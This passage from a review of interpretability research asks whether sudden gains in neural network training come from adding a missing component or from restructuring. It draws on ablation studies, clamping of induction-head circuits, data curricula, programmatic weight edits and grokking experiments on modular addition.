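Most of these experiments used finished models. Mian Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, instead removed components at many points during thirteen training runs of nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT. The network learned to predict the next item in cyclic sequences. At each saved state, Wang set the outputs of four attention and MLP branches to zero, one at a time and then in all six pairs. The changes in the right answer's lead over other answers showed how much each of 23 groups of targets depended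 on each branch.

Wang made these measurements before and after 72 individual training updates. In 228 of 1,636 valid comparisons (14%), a different branch became the main support for the group. The division of work among the branches shifted by 0.21 on average when the network gained or lost an ability, and by 0.03 when it did not. Wang concludes that learning consists of persistent reorganisation of this support.

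That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. If two branches contribute 34% and 33%, a tiny change can swap their ranks, so a count of swaps needs a minimum size for each swap and a measure of how often swaps happen by chance. A change in which branch matters most could also be turnover, or one part strengthening relative to another. Wang also reports that all 138 combinations of branch pair and target group were non-additive at every checkpoint, but almost nothing in a nonlinear network is exactly additive. Wang tested only four large parts, removed them only by zeroing them, and made many comparisons using the same thirteen runs.

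In another experiment, more relevant to completion, Wang took a network that had just gained the ability and replaced each branch in turn with its version from just before the gain. Accuracy fell in all 52 cases. Under completion, the older parts should work about as well in their earlier versions, as long as the new part stays in place. The result is therefore some evidence against completion, but the 52 cases include drops of any size, and one new computation could have formed across several branches at once.

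The work is a preprint by a single author that uses its own terms, such as "generation facts", and makes very broad claims about training and inference. A companion preprint, *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026), repeats the counts and extends the tests to five other kinds of network. One training run in the companion failed a criterion set in advance. Until other researchers repeat the experiments, the 14% is best treated as a hint that the most important part can change often during training.

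### An ablation protocol

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Test the component tasks, the target task and a few unrelated tasks at checkpoints shortly before and shortly after the jump. Record the scores of the right and wrong answers as well as accuracy.
2. Remove the candidate part at both checkpoints. Use mean ablation and at least one other replacement, and where matched pairs of inputs exist, try several doses between the part's normal value and its partner's.
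3. Remove random parts of the same number and kind, for comparison.
4. Remove the candidate again together with any parts whose effect grows in its absence.
5. Put the pre-jump versions of the older parts into the later network, one at a time.

The claim that a network only gained a missing component is stronger if removing that component makes the target task fail whatever replaces it, performance on the component tasks returns to its level before the jump, and the older parts still work when swapped for their earlier versions. Damage to the component tasks favours reorganisation only if it is greater than both the damage from removing random parts and the damage to unrelated tasks.

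Completion also requires that performance on the component tasks does not fall below its old level, and a small test can miss a drop. The table gives the smallest effects that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, assuming accuracies near 50% and different questions in each condition.

| Questions per condition | Fall in one task | Interaction between two parts |
|---|---|---|
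| 200 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 4,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Li and Subramani used 200 questions per task, which is far too few to detect their smaller gap of 0.7 points between a task's own circuit and another's for any one task and model. Aghilar and colleagues recommend running all four conditions of an interaction on the same samples, which reduces the noise if results from conditions that differ by one removal are more alike than results from conditions that differ by two. They also give a worst-case bound, under which it takes about 4,060 samples per condition to keep the error in an interaction under 10 points with 95% confidence.

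In the capitals example, 200 questions would be enough to detect the large invented effects. In a real network, a new part that also contributed slightly to a component task could go undetected even with 1,000. Asking more questions also doesn't reveal differences between training runs. If a network can gain the same ability by completion in one run and by restructuring in another, only ablations in several runs would show it.

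## Interventions during training

Ablating a finished network shows which parts an ability needs, but not why the ability appeared when it did, because a necessary part may have formed long before the ability appeared or only afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes this point about induction heads. If removing an induction head stops a finished model from copying, the model's copying depends on that head at that moment, but the formation of the induction circuit may not have produced the ability. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the training and see whether the ability then comes earlier, later or not at all.

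### Supplying and withholding a part

If the imaginary model that names capitals lacked only the head connecting its two lookups, adding that head to a checkpoint from before the jump should let the model answer the combined question immediately, without further training. If researchers prevented the head from forming, both lookups should develop as usual, but the model should keep failing the combined question. If the model instead had to reorganise its representations, adding the head alone should do little, because the first lookup would still write its answer in a direction that the second can't read.

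In an early experiment of this kind, described by Barez and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) built the previous-token head's job into the attention calculation itself, so that an induction circuit no longer needed two layers. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop in-context learning, then developed it, and in deeper models the transition came earlier than usual. The one-layer models had therefore lacked information about the previous word. In the deeper models, the rest of the circuit was apparently not already in place, because the transition still took some training.

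### Clamping

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the same circuit in more detail in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a year before their work on competing strategies. They used similar two-layer networks, with no MLP blocks, and the same kind of task with labelled handwritten characters, but drew the labels at random for every sequence, so the network could not memorise them and had to copy the right one. The network soon learned to choose between the two available labels, which gave it 50% accuracy, and stayed there for a while before jumping to 99.99%.

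*Clamping* means holding one computation at its finished state from the first step of training, while gradient descent trains everything else. Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. It copies what it finds there to the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the activations.
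4. It matches the query to the key.
5. It copies the label to the output.

They then clamped different combinations of steps in networks that relied on a single second-layer head.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous position | All the other steps | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole job | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
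| Copying | The first layer's job and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's job and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The first layer's job and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

From these results they identified three sub-circuits, one for the first layer's job, one for matching and one for copying. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. The division also explained why the jump came later when there were more classes of character or more labels. Extra classes made matching slower to learn but not copying, and extra labels slowed copying but not matching.

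To show how smooth curves can combine into an abrupt one, Singh and colleagues used a toy model in which three lists of numbers are multiplied together. In the simplest case each list is one number, and the network must make abc equal 1. The error is ½(1 − abc)², so gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 1 − a, or 0.9. The times at which the product reaches 10% and 90% of its target are:

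| Numbers held at 1 | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| One | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Two | 0 | 2.2 |

Holding any one of the three numbers at 1 shortens the wait from 8.0 to 1.2, even though all three were equally undeveloped. So if an ability arrives earlier when researchers supply a part from the start, that doesn't show that the part was the only one missing.

Supplying the part midway is a stricter test. At time 4, halfway through the wait, each number has grown only to 0.17 and their product is 0.005. Setting one of them to 1 raises the product to only 0.03. We would also expect a small effect if the network needed restructuring, but nothing in the toy model needs rearranging. So if supplying a part brings the ability at once, that is good evidence of completion, but if it does little, the network may have needed restructuring or may have lacked several parts.

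Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison in the transformer. They took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one perfect matching, and measured the loss. Copying developed sooner than the rest of the circuit, but still abruptly. When they clamped matching throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In ordinary training, copying probably learns slowly at first because the network is not yet attending to the right label. One part of a circuit can therefore seem to appear suddenly in ordinary training, even though it would have developed steadily if the other parts had been in place.

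The study supports an explanation based on separate parts with separate jobs. It does not support completion in the strict sense used here, because several parts were not ready before the jump. They grew together and sped up one another's growth. The evidence also comes from a network that trains on a laptop in about seven minutes. Before the jump it had learned little except to choose between two labels, so it had few existing representations to reorganise, whereas a large language model that gains an ability late in training has many.

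Withholding a component was less informative than supplying one in this network. When Singh and colleagues trained it with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, any of the eight could learn the task, though later than the full network did. Preventing one head from forming would therefore not have blocked the ability. A withholding test has to block the function in every component that might perform it.

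### Changing what the network trains on

Researchers can block a function by removing the training signal that rewards it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites an experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters, in which giving some tokens more or less weight could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. The paper itself masks part of the loss in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to suppress copying throughout training. This lets researchers see how more abstract kinds of in-context learning develop without copying.

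A network might also improve suddenly because the right examples finally arrive. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this by estimating which training samples most influenced the induction heads. Influential samples from before, during and after the window when the heads emerged all helped more than random ones. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. The paper concludes that the mechanism accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold, which fits the long delay in the toy model. But the window covered only 100 steps, after 1,400 steps of training, and the unmasked 5% presumably still contained repeated phrases.

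Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, used the same attribution method to train the parts of a circuit in order. They divided the circuit into binding (linking a word to the one before it), matching, and transport of the matched value to the output. They selected passages that strongly influenced the relevant components and moved them to the first 1.2 billion tokens of training, starting with passages that exercise binding and matching together, then passages selected for matching alone. Their main model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, then trained normally to 100 billion tokens. A comparison model saw the same text in a different order. Binding became usable early in both models, but matching formed sooner in the one that followed the curriculum.

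To isolate the effect of order, the researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on the same selected passages in three different orders. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.669 with the prerequisite first, 7.687 with the two kinds of passage mixed, and 7.702 in reverse order. Order seems to matter, but the gain over mixing was only about 0.2%, each order had a single training run, and the reverse order did best on web text.

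Another control tested whether it mattered when the researchers scored the passages. Passages chosen for their influence on a network whose matching was still forming gave a loss of 3.796 after 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 3.822 for passages chosen with a finished network. This is also from one run per condition, but it suggests that the text that helps build a circuit differs from the text that matters once the circuit works. Ending the special ordering after 1.2 billion tokens gave better results at 3 billion than ending it earlier or at 2 billion.

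Across three random starting points, the curriculum lowered perplexity by 1.0% to 1.6% at 3 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens the advantage was 0.4%, from one run with each order. These results show that researchers can speed up a part's formation by training its prerequisite first, but this is only an indirect supply test because they changed the data, not the part itself. None of the heads that scored highest early in formation were among the top scorers at the end, so the curriculum supplied a function rather than a lasting component. Ordered training may also create separate parts. Barez and colleagues report that Bruijns and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one task before another and found that it formed separable circuits for the two.

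A later experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to the supply test. They chose 512 facts that a model could recall when asked directly but tended to miss when the question followed background text that didn't contain the answer. They then measured how often the model preferred the right answer to one wrong alternative after a background prompt it had not seen in training. It did so 82% of the time after training on other facts, 84% after more practice on the facts themselves, and 93% after practice at giving the answers following background text. The larger gain from practice with background text is what completion would predict if the model lacked a connection to the stored facts, although training could also have changed how the model represented them.

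### Writing an ability into the weights

Researchers can also add a missing component without any training. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 inspect a trained network and write a program that calculates new values for some of its weights. One such network turns commands into sequences of actions. Its training included "jump" only as a command by itself, and it got every longer command containing the word wrong. After the program changed 257 weights, accuracy on those longer commands rose to 99.8%, and accuracy on the old commands did not change.

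Of these weights, 128 represent the word "jump", and the program moved them to the average position of "walk", "look" and "run", so that the layers that combine those words with others could treat "jump" in the same way. The remaining 129 weights determine when the network outputs the jumping action. The first edit alone left accuracy at 0%, because the network produced one of the other three actions. The second alone gave 26.9%. By the formula for interactions between removed parts, the interaction is 99.8 − 0 − 26.9 + 0 = 72.9 points. The first edit is a small restructuring, since it moves an existing representation relative to others, and the second supplies a missing output. A sudden gain produced by both edits could not be classified as only a reorganisation or only the addition of a missing component.

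A second network controlled an agent that could walk to a named object but had never picked one up. From eight demonstrations, the language model wrote a program that reused the representations of "go" and "to" for "pick" and "up". The program also turned inactive units into a detector that triggers the pickup action when the right object is in front of the agent, and added another detector that stops the agent from walking into obstacles. Success at picking up objects rose from 0% to 98.4%, and success at the old task barely changed. This is close to a case of completion, because the new detectors use navigation that still works as before.

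These experiments show that a trained network can need only a small addition to gain an ability, but not that ordinary training makes such additions. Further training on commands generated from the grammar also gave the first network 99.6% accuracy on "jump", but it changed 152,718 weights. Training on only the few example commands given to the language model, without the grammar, raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Gradient descent may therefore produce the same ability through different changes, or fail to find the small edit. Li and colleagues also rejected any program that damaged the old abilities beyond a fixed limit, so the survival of those abilities is weak evidence of what ordinary training would preserve.

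The method did worse when the network lacked the necessary computation or features. One program added a new operation to a network that transforms strings of symbols. The new operation worked perfectly on strings of four to eight symbols, but accuracy was 6% when the task combined it with an old operation, whereas further training on generated examples reached 100%. Another program added five image classes to a classifier whose features did not separate four of them from older classes. The classifier then recognised 17.2% of the new images, compared with 21.7% for a standard method. We would expect these failures if the networks needed restructuring, but each comes from a single attempt, and the language model may have missed a better program.

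### How interventions change the rest of the network

All these methods require researchers to know what to supply. Clamping needs an account of the circuit's steps, usually taken from a finished network, and any step missing from that account goes untested. Supplying the right part in the wrong form can also fail. When Singh and colleagues copied first-layer weights from a finished network into a new one, the second layer learned much faster if the two networks had started from the same random weights. Networks that start from different weights store the same information in different directions, so the researchers clamped activations instead of weights.

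Clamping activations can still change what the other parts learn. Forcing all the first-layer heads to attend to the previous position slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help the network learn to copy. If researchers had tried only this version, they might have concluded that the network didn't need the step. Clamping everything the first layer does instead made the remaining task easier, because the clamp kept apart two kinds of information that an ordinary network holds in the same activations. This kind of clamp could hide a need for restructuring, because it supplies a convenient geometry along with the missing component.

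An intervention can also determine which of two competing mechanisms a network ends up using. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that either memorise their training data or develop an induction head, with few networks in between. It explains the split as a competition in which the sub-circuit that gets ahead early prevails, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. Two changes to training, which altered the speeds of the sub-circuits in opposite ways, shifted the point at which networks switch from one outcome to the other. Supplying a part could similarly help one mechanism prevail over another, and it would look as if the network had lacked only that part. The same problem arises with interventions on networks that grok, because memorisation and generalisation often develop side by side.

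## Grokking as a test case

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data, in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Researchers have since studied it in more detail than any other sudden gain in performance. They have worked out the algorithm that some of the trained networks use, tracked its development across checkpoints, and made the gain come earlier, later or not at all.

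### Adding numbers on a circle

The most studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a count that starts again at 113. Their one-layer transformer took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and was trained to predict their sum on this count, which has 113 possible values. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs.

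A network can get the training pairs right by memorising about 3,830 separate answers, none of which helps with a new pair. It can also use a method that works for every pair. On a clock face, nine o'clock lies at 270 degrees and five o'clock at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues' network does much the same. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is a frequency, the number of times that the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using

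cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right sum.

With a single circle, and so a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer cos(2π/113), or 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.6, because an answer that is near the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

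Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. They split the network's output into waves of different frequencies. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the MLP layer's activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five angles. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The algorithm therefore accounts for nearly all of what the finished network does, and whatever else the network does slightly hurts its answers.

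### Three phases of training

The researchers then used these ablations to define two progress measures, which they calculated throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the circular method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the circular method. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

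| Phase | Epochs | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss fell, and the network did not use the key frequencies | Adds memorised answers |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test loss stayed flat | Adds the circular method and rearranges the numbers |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss fell suddenly, and the total squared weight dropped sharply | Removes memorised answers |

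The jump in performance on new pairs came during clean-up, when the circular method was already in place. The memorised answers were right on the training pairs, but on new pairs they produced noise that drowned out the circular method. The imaginary language model's memorised table of capitals had the same effect. The jump happened because one existing mechanism stopped interfering with another, so by the working definitions it was neither completion nor restructuring. Restricted loss also kept falling during clean-up, so the circular method was still growing stronger.

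Circuit formation is harder to classify because it includes both a new arrangement and a new component. The network's existing representations of the numbers move onto circles, which changes the angles and distances among them. The network also gains neurons that multiply cosines and sines, which no part of it did before. Modular addition has no component tasks that the network could do beforehand, so we can't check whether older parts kept their roles. The phase took about 8,000 epochs, during which accuracy on new pairs hardly changed.

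The progress measures depend on knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the finished network. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the end of training and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Competition between two solutions

The three phases show when the memorised answers went away but don't fully explain why. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain it as a competition between circuits. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Together, these pressures favour whichever circuit produces higher scores from the same total weight, which Varma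 and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example, while the general method needs the same total squared weight for any number of examples. Suppose memorising took one unit of squared weight per example and the general method took 1,000 units in all. Memorising would then take less squared weight than the general method below 1,000 examples and more above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

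"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" made two surprising predictions, and experiments confirmed both. The first was that a network that has already generalised should lose the ability if it then trains on far fewer examples than the critical size, an effect called ungrokking. The second was that a network trained near the critical size should end up with a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits. In one such run, accuracy on new examples rose late in training but only to 83%. Ungrokking is especially hard to explain if the network only gained a missing component, because that component should stay useful once the network has it. The smaller training set can be part of the original one, so the general method still gets every example right, yet the network gives it up because memorising so few examples needs smaller weights.

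Varma and colleagues also built a simulation in which nothing could be added or reorganised. It had two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was right on every example and another that was right on the training examples but confidently wrong on the rest. Training could change only how strongly each table influenced the output. The simulation produced the usual grokking curve when the general table was more efficient but slower to gain influence. When both tables gained influence at the same speed, there was no delay, and when the general table was less efficient, the simulated network never generalised. A grokking curve alone is therefore no evidence of restructuring. The researchers present the simulation only as a check on the ingredients of their explanation. It leaves out the step that matters most for restructuring, because a real network has to build its general method first.

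### The case for restructuring

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) starts with a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. If the weights start at −1 and 1, training soon moves them to 0 and 2, and the model answers 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line of values that still fit, until they reach 1 and 1, where the sum of their squares is smallest. The model now answers 8. The balance between its two existing weights has changed, and it has gained no new component.

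Musat proves that if the learning rate and weight decay are very small, larger networks that have memorised their training data keep fitting it while their weights move in the direction that shrinks them fastest. When Musat simulated this movement for the first layer of a two-layer network on modular addition, the simulation reproduced the delay before generalisation and the circular arrangement of the numbers. On this view, the network does reorganise its representations, but gradually.

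Kazanskii tried to show that a change in geometry causes the gain. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the variances of a layer's activations along its main directions, the layer's effective dimensionality is

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

D is 4 for four equal variances and 1.6 for variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) found that D in the deepest layer always fell below half its starting value before the network generalised. Kazanskii then trained networks normally for an initial period before penalising variance outside a chosen number of the strongest directions. The table gives the average number of training steps before networks generalised.

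| Task | Multilayer perceptron | With penalty | Transformer | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Modular division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Combining permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 72,600 | 48,900 |

Manipulating the geometry changes the timing by a factor of up to 52 in perceptrons and 1.5 to 2 in transformers, but this doesn't show that the fall in dimensionality produces the ability. Without the penalty, D halved after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the perceptrons took another 200,000 steps or more to generalise. A randomly initialised network also starts with a high D, so almost any learning might halve it. The penalty probably also makes memorising harder, because many memorising solutions spread their information over many weak directions, which Kazanskii offers as a working hypothesis. If so, the penalty intervenes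 in the competition that Varma and colleagues describe.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured geometry more directly, as the distance between the representations of different answers divided by the spread within each answer, using only pairs that the network had not trained on. In eight runs on modular multiplication, this ratio passed 2.5 times its baseline about 950 steps before accuracy passed 95%, and the size of the weights dropped about 450 steps after that point. This fits a general method that forms before the jump in accuracy and a clean-up that continues after it. But the order depends on the thresholds, and in a single run on permutations both signals came more than 12,000 steps before the jump.

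Changes after the jump also support the case for restructuring. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and multiplication with 59 numbers. Truong tracked the strength of each frequency in the representations of the numbers and compared it with the pattern at the end of training. The pattern kept changing after the jump. Half of that later change was complete after a median of 350 steps, and 90% after 1,250 to 1,850.

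A change that comes after the jump can't have caused it. Much of that change may also be the removal of weaker frequencies. If five key frequencies each have strength 1, the other 24 each have strength 0.2, and training then removes the 24, the similarity to the final pattern rises from 0.92 to 1 even though the five key frequencies have not changed.

Some evidence comes from larger networks. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared checkpoints of image classifiers from before and after a late improvement in accuracy. Standard methods for making a network forget chosen training examples did less damage to the other knowledge in the later checkpoints. Liang and Li infer that the representations had become more modular, but the later checkpoints had also trained five to six times as long, which could have had this effect independently of the improvement in accuracy.

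### Learning the method without the delay

If the ability to generalise came from reorganising memorised knowledge, a network should not be able to skip memorising. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) built transformers that generalised without memorising first. One change to the architecture rescaled every activation vector to length 1 and limited the size of the output scores, so the network could store information only in the directions of its activations. On modular addition, standard transformers took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise, while those with fixed lengths and no weight decay took 2,480. In the modified transformers, accuracy on training pairs and new pairs rose together from the start.

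Another change removed the delay on its own. Yildirim forced attention to weigh all the input tokens equally, which doesn't hinder addition because a + b equals b + a. All ten networks with this change and ordinary normalisation generalised. In the networks that generalised, keeping only the five strongest frequencies kept accuracy above 99%, so they had learned a wave-based method too. It may not have been exactly the same method, since Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that networks can learn two different algorithms for modular addition, both of which use circles.

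These networks built their representations without a memorised solution to reorganise. The long delay in ordinary training is therefore not time that the network needs to reorganise what it has memorised. Barez and colleagues report a related result, that researchers could induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights.

Competition does not explain everything here either. Yildirim also trained the fixed-length transformers to combine permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. All ten runs without weight decay memorised the training examples perfectly but failed to generalise within 100,000 epochs, while eight of ten standard transformers generalised. So fixing the lengths does not simply prevent memorising, since it helps when the solution lies on circles but seems to hinder learning when the solution needs a different geometry. The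 ability therefore depends on how the representations are arranged, even if that arrangement develops gradually.

### Swapping weights between training runs

A network's weights can determine which circuit it will end up with before it generalises. Truong treated all the weights of a network as a single vector, with a length and a direction. Truong took pairs of networks that had started from different random weights and had not yet generalised, combined the length of one with the direction of the other, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final frequencies were closer to those of the network that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect, so disturbing the weights does not by itself explain the result. The length had a weaker influence, moving the time of generalisation about 30% of the way towards that of the network that supplied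 it.

Truong also gradually turned one network's weight vector towards the other's while keeping its length fixed. The final frequencies stayed close to the original network's until some point in the turn, then switched abruptly. Networks with large weights, which were further from generalising, switched after 24% to 44% of the turn, and those with small weights after 64% to 89%. A network therefore becomes harder to divert as it approaches the jump. This fits a circuit that has been growing for some time and is difficult to reconcile with a reorganisation that begins at the jump.

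No two of the 32 runs on either task ended with nearly the same pattern of frequencies. The average similarity between runs was 0.18 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. It would be 0.17 if each network picked five of the 29 distinct frequencies available with 59 numbers at random and used them equally. So the networks may well have learned the same algorithm with different frequencies, which would be like turnover within a run, but between runs. However, Truong measured only the representations of the numbers, so these results don't show that the algorithm was the same.

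### Old facts in an existing path

Completion is unlikely in modular addition, because the network starts with no simpler abilities to join. Two-step questions are a better test. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts of the form "the wife of A is B" and on questions that chain two facts, such as when A's wife was born. The networks passed each input through the same layers repeatedly, so a fact stored in those layers was available at both steps. Training included every fact but left 2,000 of them out of the chained questions, and the target task was to answer chained questions that used those 2,000.

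A network answered its training questions correctly after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to represent the right intermediate answer (B in the example) for questions that used a reserved fact. The network learned to use that answer only later, and its accuracy levelled off after a million steps. So for part of training it had a representation that it did not use, like the inert layouts that Lepori and colleagues found in language models.

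He and colleagues then trained another network on extra chained questions in which each reserved fact appeared in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, it reached every correct answer on the target task through the right intermediate answer, as the network that had grokked did. They conclude that both networks follow the same reasoning path, which forms early for the ordinary facts, and that the long delay is the time needed to bring the reserved facts into that path.

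Further training on 2,000 new facts helps to show what was missing. The network could often answer a question at once if the question used a new fact as its first step and an old fact as its second. If the new fact came second, the network found the right intermediate answer but needed more training before it could use the new fact to reach the final one. This resembles completion, because the old path keeps its role while the network learns to reach more facts through it. But the gain is spread over thousands of facts, and no single added part explains it.

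The claim that the paths are identical is too strong. He and colleagues identified a path by checking whether they could decode the intermediate answer from the middle layers, but two networks could both contain that answer and use it differently. Another of their experiments shows why some check inside the network is essential. When the extra questions placed reserved facts only in the second position, the network produced an ordinary grokking curve but did not use the intermediate answer to reach its correct answers. After further training on new facts, it memorised them but couldn't chain them with old ones. All these results come from transformers with shared layers, which they say are the only transformers known to learn this kind of chaining.

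### Which explanation fits which task

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews studies of other tasks, not all of which follow the pattern of modular addition. In sparse parity, the right answer depends on whether a few hidden input digits contain an odd number of ones. William Merrill and colleagues found that a large group of neurons first fits the training data, then a small group grows rapidly while most of the others fade. The small group alone can then reproduce the network's answers. This growth is a form of strengthening, and it ends with one mechanism replacing another.

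Zhiwei Xu and colleagues trained networks to classify points in four clusters after giving some of the training points the wrong label. The networks generalised late but still reproduced the wrong labels, so they did not need to discard their memorised answers. They improved because their features gradually lined up with the clusters. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay, and attribute it to the network first relying on its random initial features and only later changing them to suit the task. These results are the best support for restructuring because a change in representations explains the improvement, although the evidence doesn't always distinguish rearranged features from new ones.

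| Task and phase | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Modular addition, before the jump | Gradual restructuring, with new parts added |
| Modular addition, the jump itself | A shift between two mechanisms already present |
| Modular addition, after the jump | Mostly removal, perhaps with some restructuring |
| Two-step questions | Completion, one fact at a time |
| Sparse parity | Strengthening of a small circuit that replaces a larger one |
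| Clusters with wrong labels | Gradual restructuring, or new features |

The verdicts in the table depend on what each study measured. Researchers know the finished algorithm for modular addition in detail, so they could identify the removal of memorised answers as the immediate cause of the jump. For the two-step questions, they have decoded one intermediate answer but have not ablated the path. The verdict of completion could therefore change if removing the older parts had different effects before and after the gain.

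## Whether the Gestalt distinction survives translation into mechanisms

Some of the verdicts on grokking included both restructuring and completion, and others included neither. Researchers may need better measurements, or the Gestalt distinction may not fit networks. One can defend the distinction by tying it to whether the earlier solution can still be recovered inside the new one. One can also argue that it disappears in networks because a new part always disturbs the old ones, or that it is really several distinctions that the Gestalt psychologists treated as one.

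### Parts and wholes in a network

The Gestalt psychologists held that a part gets its role from the whole. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* quotes Koffka's reason, that "summing is a meaningless procedure, whereas the whole-part relationship is meaningful". Much of what a transformer does is summing. Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total that later components read. For a given input, the layers after a head don't affect what it adds, but they do affect how that addition changes the final answer.

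The Gestalt claim therefore has two versions in a network. If a part's role is its effect on the answer, the claim is true of almost every component, as self-repair illustrates. The working definitions instead take a part's role to be how it turns inputs into outputs. In that sense, the branch on Köhler's stick kept its role when it caught on the bar.

Part of the Gestalt claim still holds, because an algorithm is a property of the whole network and can change even when most of the parts do not.

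### Recovering the old solution

On the view that the Gestalt distinction survives translation into mechanisms, completion adds to what the network already had without replacing it. Readouts that served the component tasks before the gain still work afterwards, and removing the new part returns the network to its earlier state. Learning fractions is similar, because a child who learns them can still add whole numbers (2 + 3 = 5 becomes 2/1 + 3/1 = 5/1). If the child instead came to add everything as hours on a clock, 9 + 5 would become 2, and the child could not recover 14 from that answer.

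Whether a network reorganised its representations or only gained a missing component depends on which of the old relations one tries to recover. A child who learns fractions after whole numbers has only gained new numbers, and addition still works as before. But 2 was the next number after 1, and among fractions 1 has no next number, since 3/2 lies between 1 and 2 and there is always another fraction closer to 1. The component tasks can settle which relations matter. If one of them requires the network to name the next number, then learning fractions isn't completion with respect to that task. Because the answer depends on the tasks, researchers should list them before they look inside the network.

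A harder objection to answer is that a model case of restructuring passes the test for completion. Ohlsson (1990), in *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*, taught elementary theorems to three psychology students and recorded about nine hours of them thinking aloud as they solved problems. One student wanted to prove that two angles of a triangle were equal. He knew they would be if the sides opposite them, ED and EC, were equal, but he got stuck trying to prove that. Then he noticed that ED and EC were also matching sides of two other triangles, which he had already proved congruent, so the sides had to be equal. He soon finished the proof.

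The student learned no new theorem and drew no new line, so a Gestalt psychologist would call this restructuring. But the finished proof still uses his earlier view of the figure, so the recoverability test counts the new view as an addition. The proof uses ED and EC as sides of the two other triangles to show that they are equal, then as sides of the first triangle to get from equal sides to equal angles.

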